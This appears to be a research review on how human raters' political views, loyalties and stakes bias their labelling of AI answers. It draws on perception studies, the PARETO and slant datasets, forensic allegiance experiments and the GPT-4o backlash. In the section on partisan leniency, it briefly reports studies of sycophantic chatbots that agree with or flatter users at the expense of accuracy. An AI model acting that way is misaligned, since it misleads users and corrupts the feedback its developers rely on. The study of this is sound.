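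Among the students hoping for a letter, 72 per cent reported a B and none reported a 13. Among those hoping for a number, 61 per cent reported a 13 and 24 per cent a B. To check whether students were lying to get the juice, the researchers showed 28 others a clear B or a clear 13, and all of them reported it correctly, even when it meant drinking the vegetable mixture. That doesn't rule out lying in the first experiment, because it is easier to misreport an unclear figure than an obvious one.

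In another experiment, students classified a drawing that could be a horse or a seal while a hidden camera recorded where they looked. Among those hoping for a farm animal, 63 per cent looked first at the box marked "farm animal" and 14 per cent at the box marked "sea creature". Among those hoping for a sea creature, the figures were 31 and 42 per cent. Balcetis and Dunning argued that these first glances are too quick to plan, so the students must have seen the animal they wanted.

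Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, reviewed this and many similar studies and concluded that none of them showed a wish or belief directly altering perception. One of their tests is named after the painter El Greco. Some people once thought he painted elongated figures because an eye defect stretched everything he saw. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

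Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a finding that people rate a room as darker after thinking about something unethical they have done. The original study used a numerical scale, which Firestone and Scholl replaced with patches of grey. If the world really looked darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have disappeared. It didn't, so it must have come from how people judged the room, not how they saw it.

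They criticised the B/13 study instead for not measuring attention, since people who want to see a 13 may focus on a different part of the figure. In that case the wish changes which information reaches the eye, as closing one's eyes does, and perception then works normally on that information.

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) tested this explanation in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. In one experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and said which was faster. A correct answer paid ten cents when one dot was faster and one cent when the other was. This biased their answers towards the better-paid dot. But the speed of their eye movements, which normally tracks how fast a dot appears to be moving, showed no bias. The reward had apparently changed people's answers but not what they saw.

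In another of their experiments, 60 people searched for faint digits in two places, one of which usually offered larger rewards. They tended to look closer to the valuable place, and those who did so more were better at detecting digits there. Any advantage for the valuable place disappeared once the researchers accounted for gaze. The researchers also made people look at particular parts of ambiguous pictures, which changed what people reported seeing in the B/13 figure, but not significantly in the horse and seal. None of these experiments offered a reward for seeing one version of an ambiguous picture, so it is plausible but unproven that wishes directed the gaze of the students in 2006.

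However, Wühr and colleagues describe a study by Molenberghs and others that randomly assigned students to a red or a blue team. This was enough to bias their judgements of how quickly members of each team pressed a button. The students who showed this bias also had stronger responses in one brain region while watching their own team, so loyalty may have influenced them before they gave their answers.

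The main lesson of this dispute for raters is probably about how they search for evidence. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports an experiment in which people gathered evidence about which of two states they were in, when one was better for them. They couldn't influence which state they were in, and they earned the most by being accurate. They still stopped gathering evidence sooner when it pointed to the state they wanted, and a smaller proportion of it had to favour that state to convince them. A rater checking facts could easily do the same, looking up two dates in her favourite model's answer and six in the rival's.

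### Which errors can be recovered

On this evidence, the most likely source of partisan asymmetry is classing, where raters demand more proof before they call something an error by their own side. The offside experiments support this most directly. Differences in looking are the next most likely source, and they may matter more for long texts than they did for football. There is less reason to think that loyal raters will fail to see a clearly wrong date in front of them, because everyone in the 2006 study reported a clear B or 13 correctly. Deliberate concealment seems uncommon among these volunteers, but they had no job or bonus at risk.

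The difference matters when a developer tries to repair the labels. Suppose raters score each passage from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be wrong, and the developer normally counts anything above 50 as an error. A lenient rater might score her favourite model's passages 20 points too low, so an error that deserves 60 gets 40. If the developer has used planted errors to measure her leniency, they can lower the cut-off for that model to 30 and recover the error. The developer doesn't need to know whether she demands more proof before calling her favourite wrong or finds its claims slightly more convincing, because in both cases her scores still put the passages in the right order.

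If a rater never read a paragraph, an error in it gets the same score as the correct sentences around it, so changing the cut-off cannot separate the error from them. The developer might still estimate how many errors she missed in total, but someone has to read the paragraph to find them.

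## Raters who share the view an answer takes

A rater who agrees with an answer may not favour any model or know which one wrote it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such agreement matters. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to political questions without telling them which model had written each one. Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

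### Approval of one-sided answers

The questions covered 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and nearly all came from real Reddit posts. For each question, Stray and colleagues collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 write an answer for each side of the issue, and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. The one-sided answers stated their arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. The researchers aimed for about 150 words per answer and removed bold type and headings so people would react to the content more than the layout.

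Each participant gave their own position on four issues and read one answer about each. They then marked how far they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers scored the replies from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so each step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25. They grouped participants by their position on each issue, not by party, so the same person could count as liberal on labour unions and conservative on the death penalty.

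| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Applying the double subtraction to approval instead of errors gives (0.74 − 0.48) − (0.47 − 0.75) = 0.54 for the one-sided answers, or about two steps on the scale. The two camps contributed almost equally to this gap, whereas in 1954 nearly the whole gap was about one team.

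The asymmetry seems to come much more from raters marking down answers they disagreed with than from rewarding answers they agreed with. Both camps rated answers for their own side 0.06 higher than balanced answers, and answers for the other side 0.21 lower. The comparison is imperfect because a balanced answer already contains half of what each rater wants to hear.

The ordinary answers are a better guide to everyday labelling because chatbots don't usually argue for one side. For GPT and Grok, the double subtraction gives (0.72 − 0.60) − (0.61 − 0.60) = 0.11, about a fifth of the asymmetry between the one-sided answers. As in the 1954 counts, the asymmetry comes mainly from one group, since liberals preferred GPT while conservatives approved of the two models about equally. GPT might therefore beat Grok even on a balanced panel, though nobody in the study compared two answers.

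### What approval leaves out

These results show partisan differences in approval, but they don't show whether partisans also differ in the errors they notice. A liberal who disapproves of a conservative answer may have found a false claim in it, or may accept every fact and reject its values. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values. They didn't plant any errors, and none of their seven statements was about the answer's accuracy.

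Participants also wrote comments about what they liked and disliked, which the researchers sorted by topic using a language model. Among comments on one-sided answers that people strongly disliked, 4 per cent complained about factual inaccuracies, 7 per cent about faulty logic and 60 per cent about one-sidedness. People strongly disliked about 14 per cent of the one-sided answers, which means roughly 40 complaints about facts and 70 about logic in the whole study. The researchers broke these figures down by type of answer, not by the participant's side, and didn't check whether the complaints were correct. Participants may also have noticed errors they didn't mention, because they were asked what they disliked and had no reason to list every mistake.

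The favourable comments give stronger hints that some readers may have taken agreement as a sign of accuracy. Of the favourable comments on one-sided answers, 26 per cent praised factual accuracy, compared with 13 per cent of those on balanced answers. But readers of balanced answers may have mentioned accuracy less often because they could praise the balance instead, as 66 per cent of the comments on those answers did.

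People also rated one-sided answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced ones. The average difference was 2 per cent or less, even though the one-sided answers left out the other side's case completely. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar result, with 7 per cent of people describing an AI that flattered and agreed with them as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent for one that didn't. Readers may not notice a missing counter-argument, or may notice and think it doesn't deserve the space.

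Asking people directly about accuracy might not help much. In PARETO, ratings of fairness, bias and approval tended to rise and fall together. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research on news in which ratings of accuracy, honesty and completeness also measured a single general impression.

### A slant that both parties see

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans about which way AI answers leaned politically. The answers came from 24 models and covered 30 political topics. Participants compared anonymised answers head to head, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. This is closer to preference labelling than PARETO's single ratings, although judging which way an answer leans is different from judging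 which answer is better.

Many Democrats saw the slant in left-leaning answers, which they should have seen as neutral if people simply favoured their own side. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, so party affected the size of the perceived slant but didn't determine its direction.

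Participants also perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They couldn't see the companies' names, so they must have been responding to something in the text. They rated the models of Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, although PARETO later found almost no lean in xAI's Grok. The two studies used different questions and different versions of Grok, so a developer can't assume that a model keeps the same political lean from one version to the next.

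Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated the study in late summer 2025. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the new results, Hall writes that Republicans again saw more left slant, but Democrats also saw it in three of five major models. People in each party rated answers slanted their own way higher than other people did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest in quality.

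This seems to conflict with PARETO, where people gave slightly higher approval to answers for their own side than to balanced ones. One possible reason is that participants also decided which answers had no slant, and may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it. Another is that PARETO matched each answer to the reader's position on that issue. A party label is a cruder guide to those positions, since a Republican may well support labour unions.

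### When both sides think an answer is against them

People with strong views can also judge a balanced account more harshly than a neutral reader. In Vallone and colleagues' Beirut study, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students both thought the same news reports were biased against their side. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect. Each group expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its side, and students who knew more about the crisis saw more bias. If AI answers have the same effect, hiring well-informed raters could make the problem worse.

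One explanation is that partisans think most of the good evidence is on their side, so a report that gives both sides equal time seems to them to leave out much of what matters. A rater who campaigns for rent control might read a balanced answer the same way and mark the space it gives to landlords' arguments as an error.

Simple favouritism and the hostile media effect make different predictions:

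| | Balanced answer | Answer that leans left |
|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Both sides are content, or each sees a slant in its own favour as fair | Conservatives see a slant, and liberals see little or none |
| Hostile media effect | Conservatives see a left slant, and liberals see a right slant | Both see a left slant, but conservatives see more of it |

The last prediction comes from later research on openly slanted news, in which both sides recognised the slant but the side under attack thought it was stronger. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found something close to this. But mild favouritism that makes a slant seem smaller, without hiding it completely, would produce the same result, so the balanced answers are a better test.

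PARETO gives little sign of a general hostile media effect on balanced answers. Both camps approved of them on average, strongly disliked only 4 per cent of them, and tended to disagree that the answers were biased against their view. But on some issues people were much less happy to see the other side's case. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when a balanced answer replaced a conservative one, and on police funding liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

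The effect may have been weak because it depends on strong feelings, and PARETO recruited ordinary Americans without selecting for commitment to the issues. The source of a text can also matter. Gunther and Schmitt (2004) gave people on both sides of the debate about genetically modified food the same text, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. The partisans saw the newspaper version as hostile, but thought the essay's arguments favoured their own view. Readers may likewise see less hostility in AI answers. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, cite evidence that people perceive less partisan bias in content when they think an AI produced it.

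### Do people miss errors in answers they agree with?

Judging slant is very different from finding errors. Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, provides closer evidence because its users marked individual tweets as misleading and rated one another's explanations. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that users' partisanship predicted these judgements much better than the content did. Users were more likely to call a tweet misleading if its author was on the other political side, and more likely to rate the other side's explanations as unhelpful.

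Birdwatch users chose which tweets to check, so some of the partisan difference may come from where they looked. A Democrat who mostly checks Republicans' tweets will report more Republican mistakes even if she judges every tweet fairly. She can also see who wrote each tweet, which makes it hard to separate her reaction to the author from her reaction to the claim. Preference labelling usually avoids both problems, because the developer chooses the answers and can hide which model wrote them.

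Stray and colleagues cite *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* (Martel, Allen and others, 2025) as evidence that partisan checking can also work well. Perhaps people on each side look hard for mistakes that the other side would let through. If so, a developer might catch more errors by showing every answer to raters from both sides, provided it collects the errors they find as well as their votes.

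He and colleagues studied what happens when an AI makes the mistake. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, half of which were false, then asked a chatbot about the headlines and rated them again. The researchers set up one chatbot to use left-leaning news sources and present a left-leaning perspective, and another to do the same for the right. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The chatbots gave the correct verdict 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

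When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Participants mostly followed the chatbot whether or not it shared their politics. The clearest exception was with true headlines that didn't suit them, where trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

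This shows that people often accept an AI's errors, but not that they accept more of them from an AI they agree with. The researchers' statistical model estimated the effects of the verdict and of political distance separately, so it can't show whether a wrong verdict was more convincing when it came from a like-minded chatbot. In addition, participants rated the headlines and were never asked to look for mistakes in the chatbot's answers.

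He and colleagues report one result on partisan leniency, from their second experiment, that is weak evidence either way until they resolve an inconsistency. They write that trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the reader's politics, which would suggest leniency. But their coefficient for the distance between the headline and the reader's politics is positive (0.157), which implies that trust fell less when the headline did not suit the reader.

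Early research on preference data raised a similar concern. In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, answers that agreed with users could be favoured even when they were no more truthful, as Naveed and Fain (2026) note in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. In one of Naveed and Fain's own experiments, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

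People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This resembles the pattern in PARETO, where disagreement hurt an answer more than agreement helped it. Extra agreement may also have had little room to help, because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

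On an accuracy test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9 per cent and the most agreeable one 8.7 per cent. But the participants discussed other questions, which had no agreed right answer, so their ratings don't show that they missed any errors. None of these studies planted known errors in answers arguing for opposite views and then compared how many raters on each side found.

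### Prior beliefs or bias?

If researchers ran that experiment and found that raters missed more errors in answers they agreed with, the raters would not necessarily be biased. People who start with different beliefs can apply the same standard to the same claim and reasonably reach different conclusions.

Suppose an answer states that rent control cut new building in a city by 15 per cent. Before reading it, an opponent of rent control gave this claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, and a supporter gave it 30 per cent. Both think the chatbot is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then doubles each person's odds. The opponent's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89 per cent, and the supporter's rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46 per cent. If both flag any claim they think is more likely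 false than true, only the supporter flags this one.

A biased rater would apply different standards of evidence depending on which claim she wanted to be true. She might count the chatbot's statement as good evidence when it helps her side and ignore it when it doesn't, or demand near-certainty before flagging a claim she likes. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* notes that researchers have used it more often than a rival account to explain why people accept information selectively. But differences in prior belief can produce many of the same results, so the wider use of this explanation doesn't show that it is correct.

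The two are especially hard to separate when people trust different sources. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are really disputes about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. In the chatbot experiments, conservatives trusted true headlines from fact-checking sites less than liberals did, even after the chatbot had correctly confirmed them. According to He and colleagues, conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes may partly explain this, since the chatbots had to cite such sites where possible. A reader who thinks Snopes is unreliable has a reason to discount what it reports, though she may not have good reasons for distrusting it.

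Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can't distinguish leniency from sincere belief either. A rater who sincerely thinks her side's claims are more likely to be true will flag fewer of them, whether or not they are correct. Her c will be higher and her d′ may stay the same, just as if she were being lenient.

Researchers could ask each rater how likely a claim is to be true before showing her the answer that contains it. They could then estimate which claims she would flag from her prior beliefs alone, and check whether a partisan gap remained. But raters may not report their beliefs accurately, and stating them in advance might make raters more careful than usual.

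A better test would put the same false claim into arguments for opposite conclusions. Suppose two answers wrongly state that a city's housing vacancy rate fell to 2 per cent in 2019. One uses the figure to argue that tenants need rent control because they have nowhere else to go. The other uses it to argue that the city should build more homes instead of controlling rents. A rater's prior belief about the vacancy rate is the same in both cases. If supporters of rent control flag the figure mainly in the second answer, and opponents mainly in the first, different beliefs about the vacancy rate can't explain the pattern.

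One innocent explanation would remain. A rater may trust a model's figures more when it reaches what they consider the right conclusion, because they think such a model is generally more careful. Researchers could remove that reason by telling raters that errors were planted at random, regardless of which side each answer took.

They could then show everyone the city's official vacancy figures. Raters who missed the error because of an honest prior belief should correct their labels, at least if they trust the city's figures. If a rater still excuses the mistake in one answer and condemns it in the other, the cause is different, and better information alone may not fix it.

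## Raters with a loyalty to the model or a stake in the result

Raters can favour a model even when its answers contain no opinions, because they are attached to it or gain something if it wins. The closest experiment on the effect of having something to gain comes from American courts, where each side in a case can hire its own psychologist. Professional ethics require these experts to be impartial, but their findings tend to favour the side that hired them, a pattern psychologists call adversarial allegiance.

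### A fake job for forensic experts

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same set of sex offenders from their files. The experts, who thought the job was real, had attended two days of free training and agreed to return a few weeks later as consultants, at $100 a file. A lawyer then met them for 15 minutes and told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

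He also gave a slightly partisan talk, saying that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending when speaking as a defence lawyer, and that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend when speaking as a prosecutor. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that he hinted more paid work might follow.

The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score out of 40 for psychopathic traits, and some of its items call for personal judgement, such as whether the offender is superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending and leaves less room for judgement. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) give these results:

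| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| How much higher the prosecution's experts scored | About 3 points on each of the three main files | Less, and significantly so on only one of four files |
| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored much higher | 29% | 18–20% |

"Much higher" means more than two standard errors of measurement higher, or about six points on the PCL-R. Across both instruments, the sides differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. That is a large effect, though smaller than the gap of about 1.2 in the 1954 counts of Dartmouth's fouls.

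The percentages in the table are shares of pairs, not of experts. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two were meeting in court. The experiment can't show how many experts were biased, because each worked for only one side and we don't know what score they would have given for the other.

Marcus Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would put the prosecution expert's score more than six points higher in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. Comparing the observed 29 per cent with 3 probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35. If scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of three points, with 29 per cent of gaps above six, implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about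 5.4 points. With that spread and no average gap, the prosecution's score would still be more than six points higher in about 13 per cent of pairs, so on this rough calculation allegiance roughly doubled the rate.

When the researchers revealed the deception, the experts accepted that allegiance exists but thought other people had it. Those in public-sector jobs suspected private practitioners, and experienced experts and newcomers suspected each other. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". An expert's experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders were all unrelated to the effect, so the researchers couldn't predict who was vulnerable.

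### Choosing a side or receiving one

In the 1954 study, the students had chosen their colleges, so the two groups may have differed before the game. Real court cases have the same problem, since a lawyer can look for an expert who already agrees with her. Murrie and colleagues avoided it by randomly assigning experts to sides. Before they met the lawyer, the two groups were, on average, about equally strict, experienced and worried about sex offenders. The difference in their scores must therefore come from something that happened afterwards.

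Random assignment also serves the same purpose as the second bracket in the formula for partisan asymmetry, which removes differences in general strictness. So an experimenter who randomly assigned raters to "work for" model A or model B could learn something even from only the errors the raters counted in A.

What changed the experts' scores is less clear. Both groups earned the same fee, so the fee alone can't explain why their scores diverged. The experts may have wanted more work from the same client, felt part of a team, or simply believed the lawyer. An expert who hears that these offenders are an unusually dangerous group has a reason to score them higher, even if she doesn't care who wins. Similarly, a developer who tells contractors that its new model is very careful with facts may change their labels without giving them any stake in the result. Boccaccini told Morgan (2013), in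 *Psychology Study Questions Merit Of Expert Testimony In Trials*, that the team didn't know whether money was the cause.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's experts shifted their judgements. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) included a neutral group in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse and told each, at random, that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The participants rated how credible the allegation was and listed the evidence that had most influenced them.

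The groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.060), but their choice of evidence did, though only just (p = 0.047). On a scale from −1 (all the evidence favours the defence) to +1 (all of it favours the alleged victim), those working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer. The court's group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether one side or both shifted their choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from the defence and the prosecution, only one of which found an allegiance effect.

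Allegiance may depend on how open the evidence is to dispute. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment by McAuliff and Arter that found allegiance only when the evidence was not badly flawed, despite the summary's title. They randomly assigned 100 experts on witness suggestibility to the prosecution or the defence and showed them a police interview with a five-year-old. When the interviewer had asked very suggestive questions, experts on both sides planned to focus on similar problems. When the interview was better, each side's experts planned testimony that favoured their client. Even then, the client did not significantly affect their ratings of the interview's quality or the child's accuracy.

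If raters behave the same way, a stake should affect arguable faults, such as a misleading emphasis, more than obviously wrong dates. The 1954 counts seem to contradict this, because most of the gap came from fouls that students marked as flagrant. But the students judged for themselves which fouls were flagrant, and Dartmouth students may have found a tackle arguable that Princeton students considered flagrant.

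Random assignment isolates the effect of being hired, but real experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. Sixty-eight per cent would work for any of the prosecution, the defence and the court. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those who refused only the prosecution supported the death penalty much less than those who would work for anyone (2.0 against 3.3 on a nine-point scale).

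Similarly, someone who admires a model may be more likely to apply for a job at the company that makes it, and the job may then make her more lenient toward its errors. An experiment like Murrie and colleagues' would measure only the effect of the job, while labels from the company's staff would reflect both effects.

### Enthusiasm for AI in general

A rater with no job at stake may still be fond of AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people who viewed AI favourably left more of its errors uncorrected. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, so sceptics didn't do better just because they worked more slowly. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they chart the size of the effect without giving a number.

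Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Enthusiasts might be especially lenient about this last kind, but the researchers did not compare participants by attitude for each type of error.

The participants seem to have formed their attitudes before the study. They caught about as many later errors whether they had seen the AI get the first three figures all wrong or all right. A bonus for accuracy didn't help much either. People who hadn't taken the attitude survey performed like the more enthusiastic half of those who had, which suggests that ordinary crowdworkers may be somewhat lenient.

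However, this was an attitude to AI in general. Someone who trusts all chatbots equally would be lenient towards both answers in a comparison. But if she misses a larger share of the errors in both answers than a sceptic does, she sees a smaller gap between them, so she is more likely to choose the worse answer because of its style or length. This helps whichever model makes more mistakes.

Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since the participants were crowdworkers. The study also did not assign participants' attitudes to AI, so the sceptics may have differed in some other way, such as being more used to checking figures.

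### Choosing a chatbot and believing it

People may pick a chatbot because it is on their side and still treat its mistakes much as they would any other chatbot's. A study of political fact-checking by He and colleagues provides evidence for this. In its second experiment, participants saw examples of the news outlets each chatbot would use, then chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. Among liberals, 88.8 per cent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 per cent of moderates, while 64.2 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

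Political agreement had much less influence on whether people believed the chatbot. In the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot matched the participant's politics. The difference had a Cliff's delta of 0.11, which the researchers call negligible. If we pick one change in trust at random for each chatbot, the matching chatbot is 11 percentage points more likely to have produced the larger rise than the smaller one.

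The chatbots' mistakes had a larger effect. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell, with a Cliff's delta of 0.37 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. These figures compare trust before and after the conversation, not one chatbot with another, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the chatbot's conclusion mattered more than which side it was on.

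Conservatives who chose their own side's chatbot also got slightly worse information. Across the two experiments, the right-leaning chatbot judged 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines correctly, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one.

But the participants had first encountered these chatbots only minutes earlier. Someone who has relied on the same model for a year may be much slower to accept that it is wrong.

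### Supporters of GPT-4o

Many users were loyal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company brought it back about a day later, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

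These users were loyal to GPT-4o rather than to OpenAI, which also made the model they disliked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly disparaged GPT-4o or the campaign to keep it. A researcher who grouped raters only by their favourite company would miss this division over models from the same company.

Many of the complaints were about quality. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users described GPT-5 as less creative and unreliable for complex professional work. Loyalty may have made its faults look worse. But these users had also spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and writing prompts that suited it. GPT-5 may have given worse answers to those prompts, in which case users could have judged its errors fairly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the same answers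 to GPT-4o's supporters and to other people.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) identified no earlier published study that had measured the claims behind the campaign. However, two informal blind comparisons had addressed the simpler question of which model's answers people preferred.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran the first at its own expense. Its 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations on personal topics, such as dating advice, and compared the two models' replies. They preferred GPT-4o 48 per cent of the time and GPT-5 43 per cent, with 9 per cent ties. Surge AI called this a clear preference, which overstates the result. If each conversation produced one verdict, GPT-4o won about 408 times and GPT-5 about 366. Even if people had no overall preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13 per cent of the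 time.

The second was a public website where anyone could vote on pairs of short answers and then see which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Many technical users liked its directness, while people who wanted emotional support or creative help often still chose GPT-4o. The sample was self-selected, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post their results.

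Both results are much closer to an even split than the intensity of the protest might suggest. The protesters may still have seen a real difference, because a minority can have a strong and consistent preference. To show how loyalty affects the errors people count, the organisers would have had to record which model each person supported beforehand and compare the faults the two camps reported.

### Stakes in labelling work

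None of these experiments used a developer's employees, contractors working for a model's maker or voters on a public leaderboard. All three groups can have something to gain from a comparison, but that doesn't always give them a reason to favour one model.

| Rater | Possible stake | When it could favour one model | When it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Bonus, promotion or pride in the product | She compares her team's model with a rival's for a product launch | Her job is to find the model's faults before release |
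| Contractor paid by the developer | More work from the same client | She knows which answer is the client's and thinks the client wants it to win | Both answers come from versions of the client's model |
| Leaderboard voter | Seeing a favourite model rank higher | She recognises its answers | She can't tell the models apart |

The employee has the most to gain or lose, and she probably knows both models well. But her stake depends on what her manager rewards. If she earns praise for finding faults, she may be harsher on her own company's model than an outsider would be. A developer that uses staff as raters should therefore find out what they would consider a good result.

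The forensic experts are most like contractors, since they were outsiders hired for a short job and had reason to hope for another. The experiment suggests that even a brief meeting with a client can shift professional judgements. But the experts knew who the client was and what it wanted to hear, while a contractor who compares two unlabelled answers for an unnamed company knows neither. If both answers come from that company's models, as they may when it is collecting training data, wanting to please the client gives her no reason to prefer one of them. She may still guess at what the client likes, such as a certain tone or length, which would bias the labels towards that style.

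A leaderboard voter usually earns nothing, and one vote hardly affects the result, but a group of devoted supporters could matter more. If 10 per cent of the people comparing models A and B always vote for A, and everyone else splits evenly, A wins 55 per cent of the votes, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score advantage of about 0.2. Supporters can do this only if they recognise A's answers, which is harder when the leaderboard hides the models' names until after the vote.

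## What instructions, written guidelines and pay change

A developer usually can't choose which model a rater likes, but it does control what she reads before she starts, how she records her judgements and what it pays her for. The simplest measure is to add a line to the instructions asking her to be fair. This could help with the steps she controls, such as how much proof she demands before calling something an error, or whether she reports an error she has recognised. It is less likely to help if she already thinks she is fair, as nearly all the fans in the offside experiments did.

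### Asking raters to be fair

In one of two experiments in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction reduced bias more. The other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

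Lord and colleagues call the request for fairness the more "demand-laden" of the two instructions, meaning that it made the researchers' wishes more obvious. If participants had only wanted to please the researchers, they should have responded to it more strongly, but they didn't. A rater can apply the other instruction by asking "Would I call this an error if the other model had written it?" when she is deciding whether a doubtful claim is wrong.

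Later results are mixed. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reports that considering the opposite has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias, but it lists no study that had used it against favouritism between social groups. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a supplier's high past score inflated people's ratings of it. Considering the opposite lowered some of these ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged.

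*What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested a related instruction in a study in which 293 people judged the guilt of an innocent suspect. Asking them to try to disprove their own belief did not make their judgements more accurate, and neither did asking them to focus on the evidence instead of the suspect. Most participants passed checks that they had understood the instructions. The researchers suggest that a brief instruction may be too weak to disrupt a bias, or add so much mental work that people fall back on intuition. It may also be easier to imagine one study with the opposite result than to look for evidence against a whole theory of a crime.

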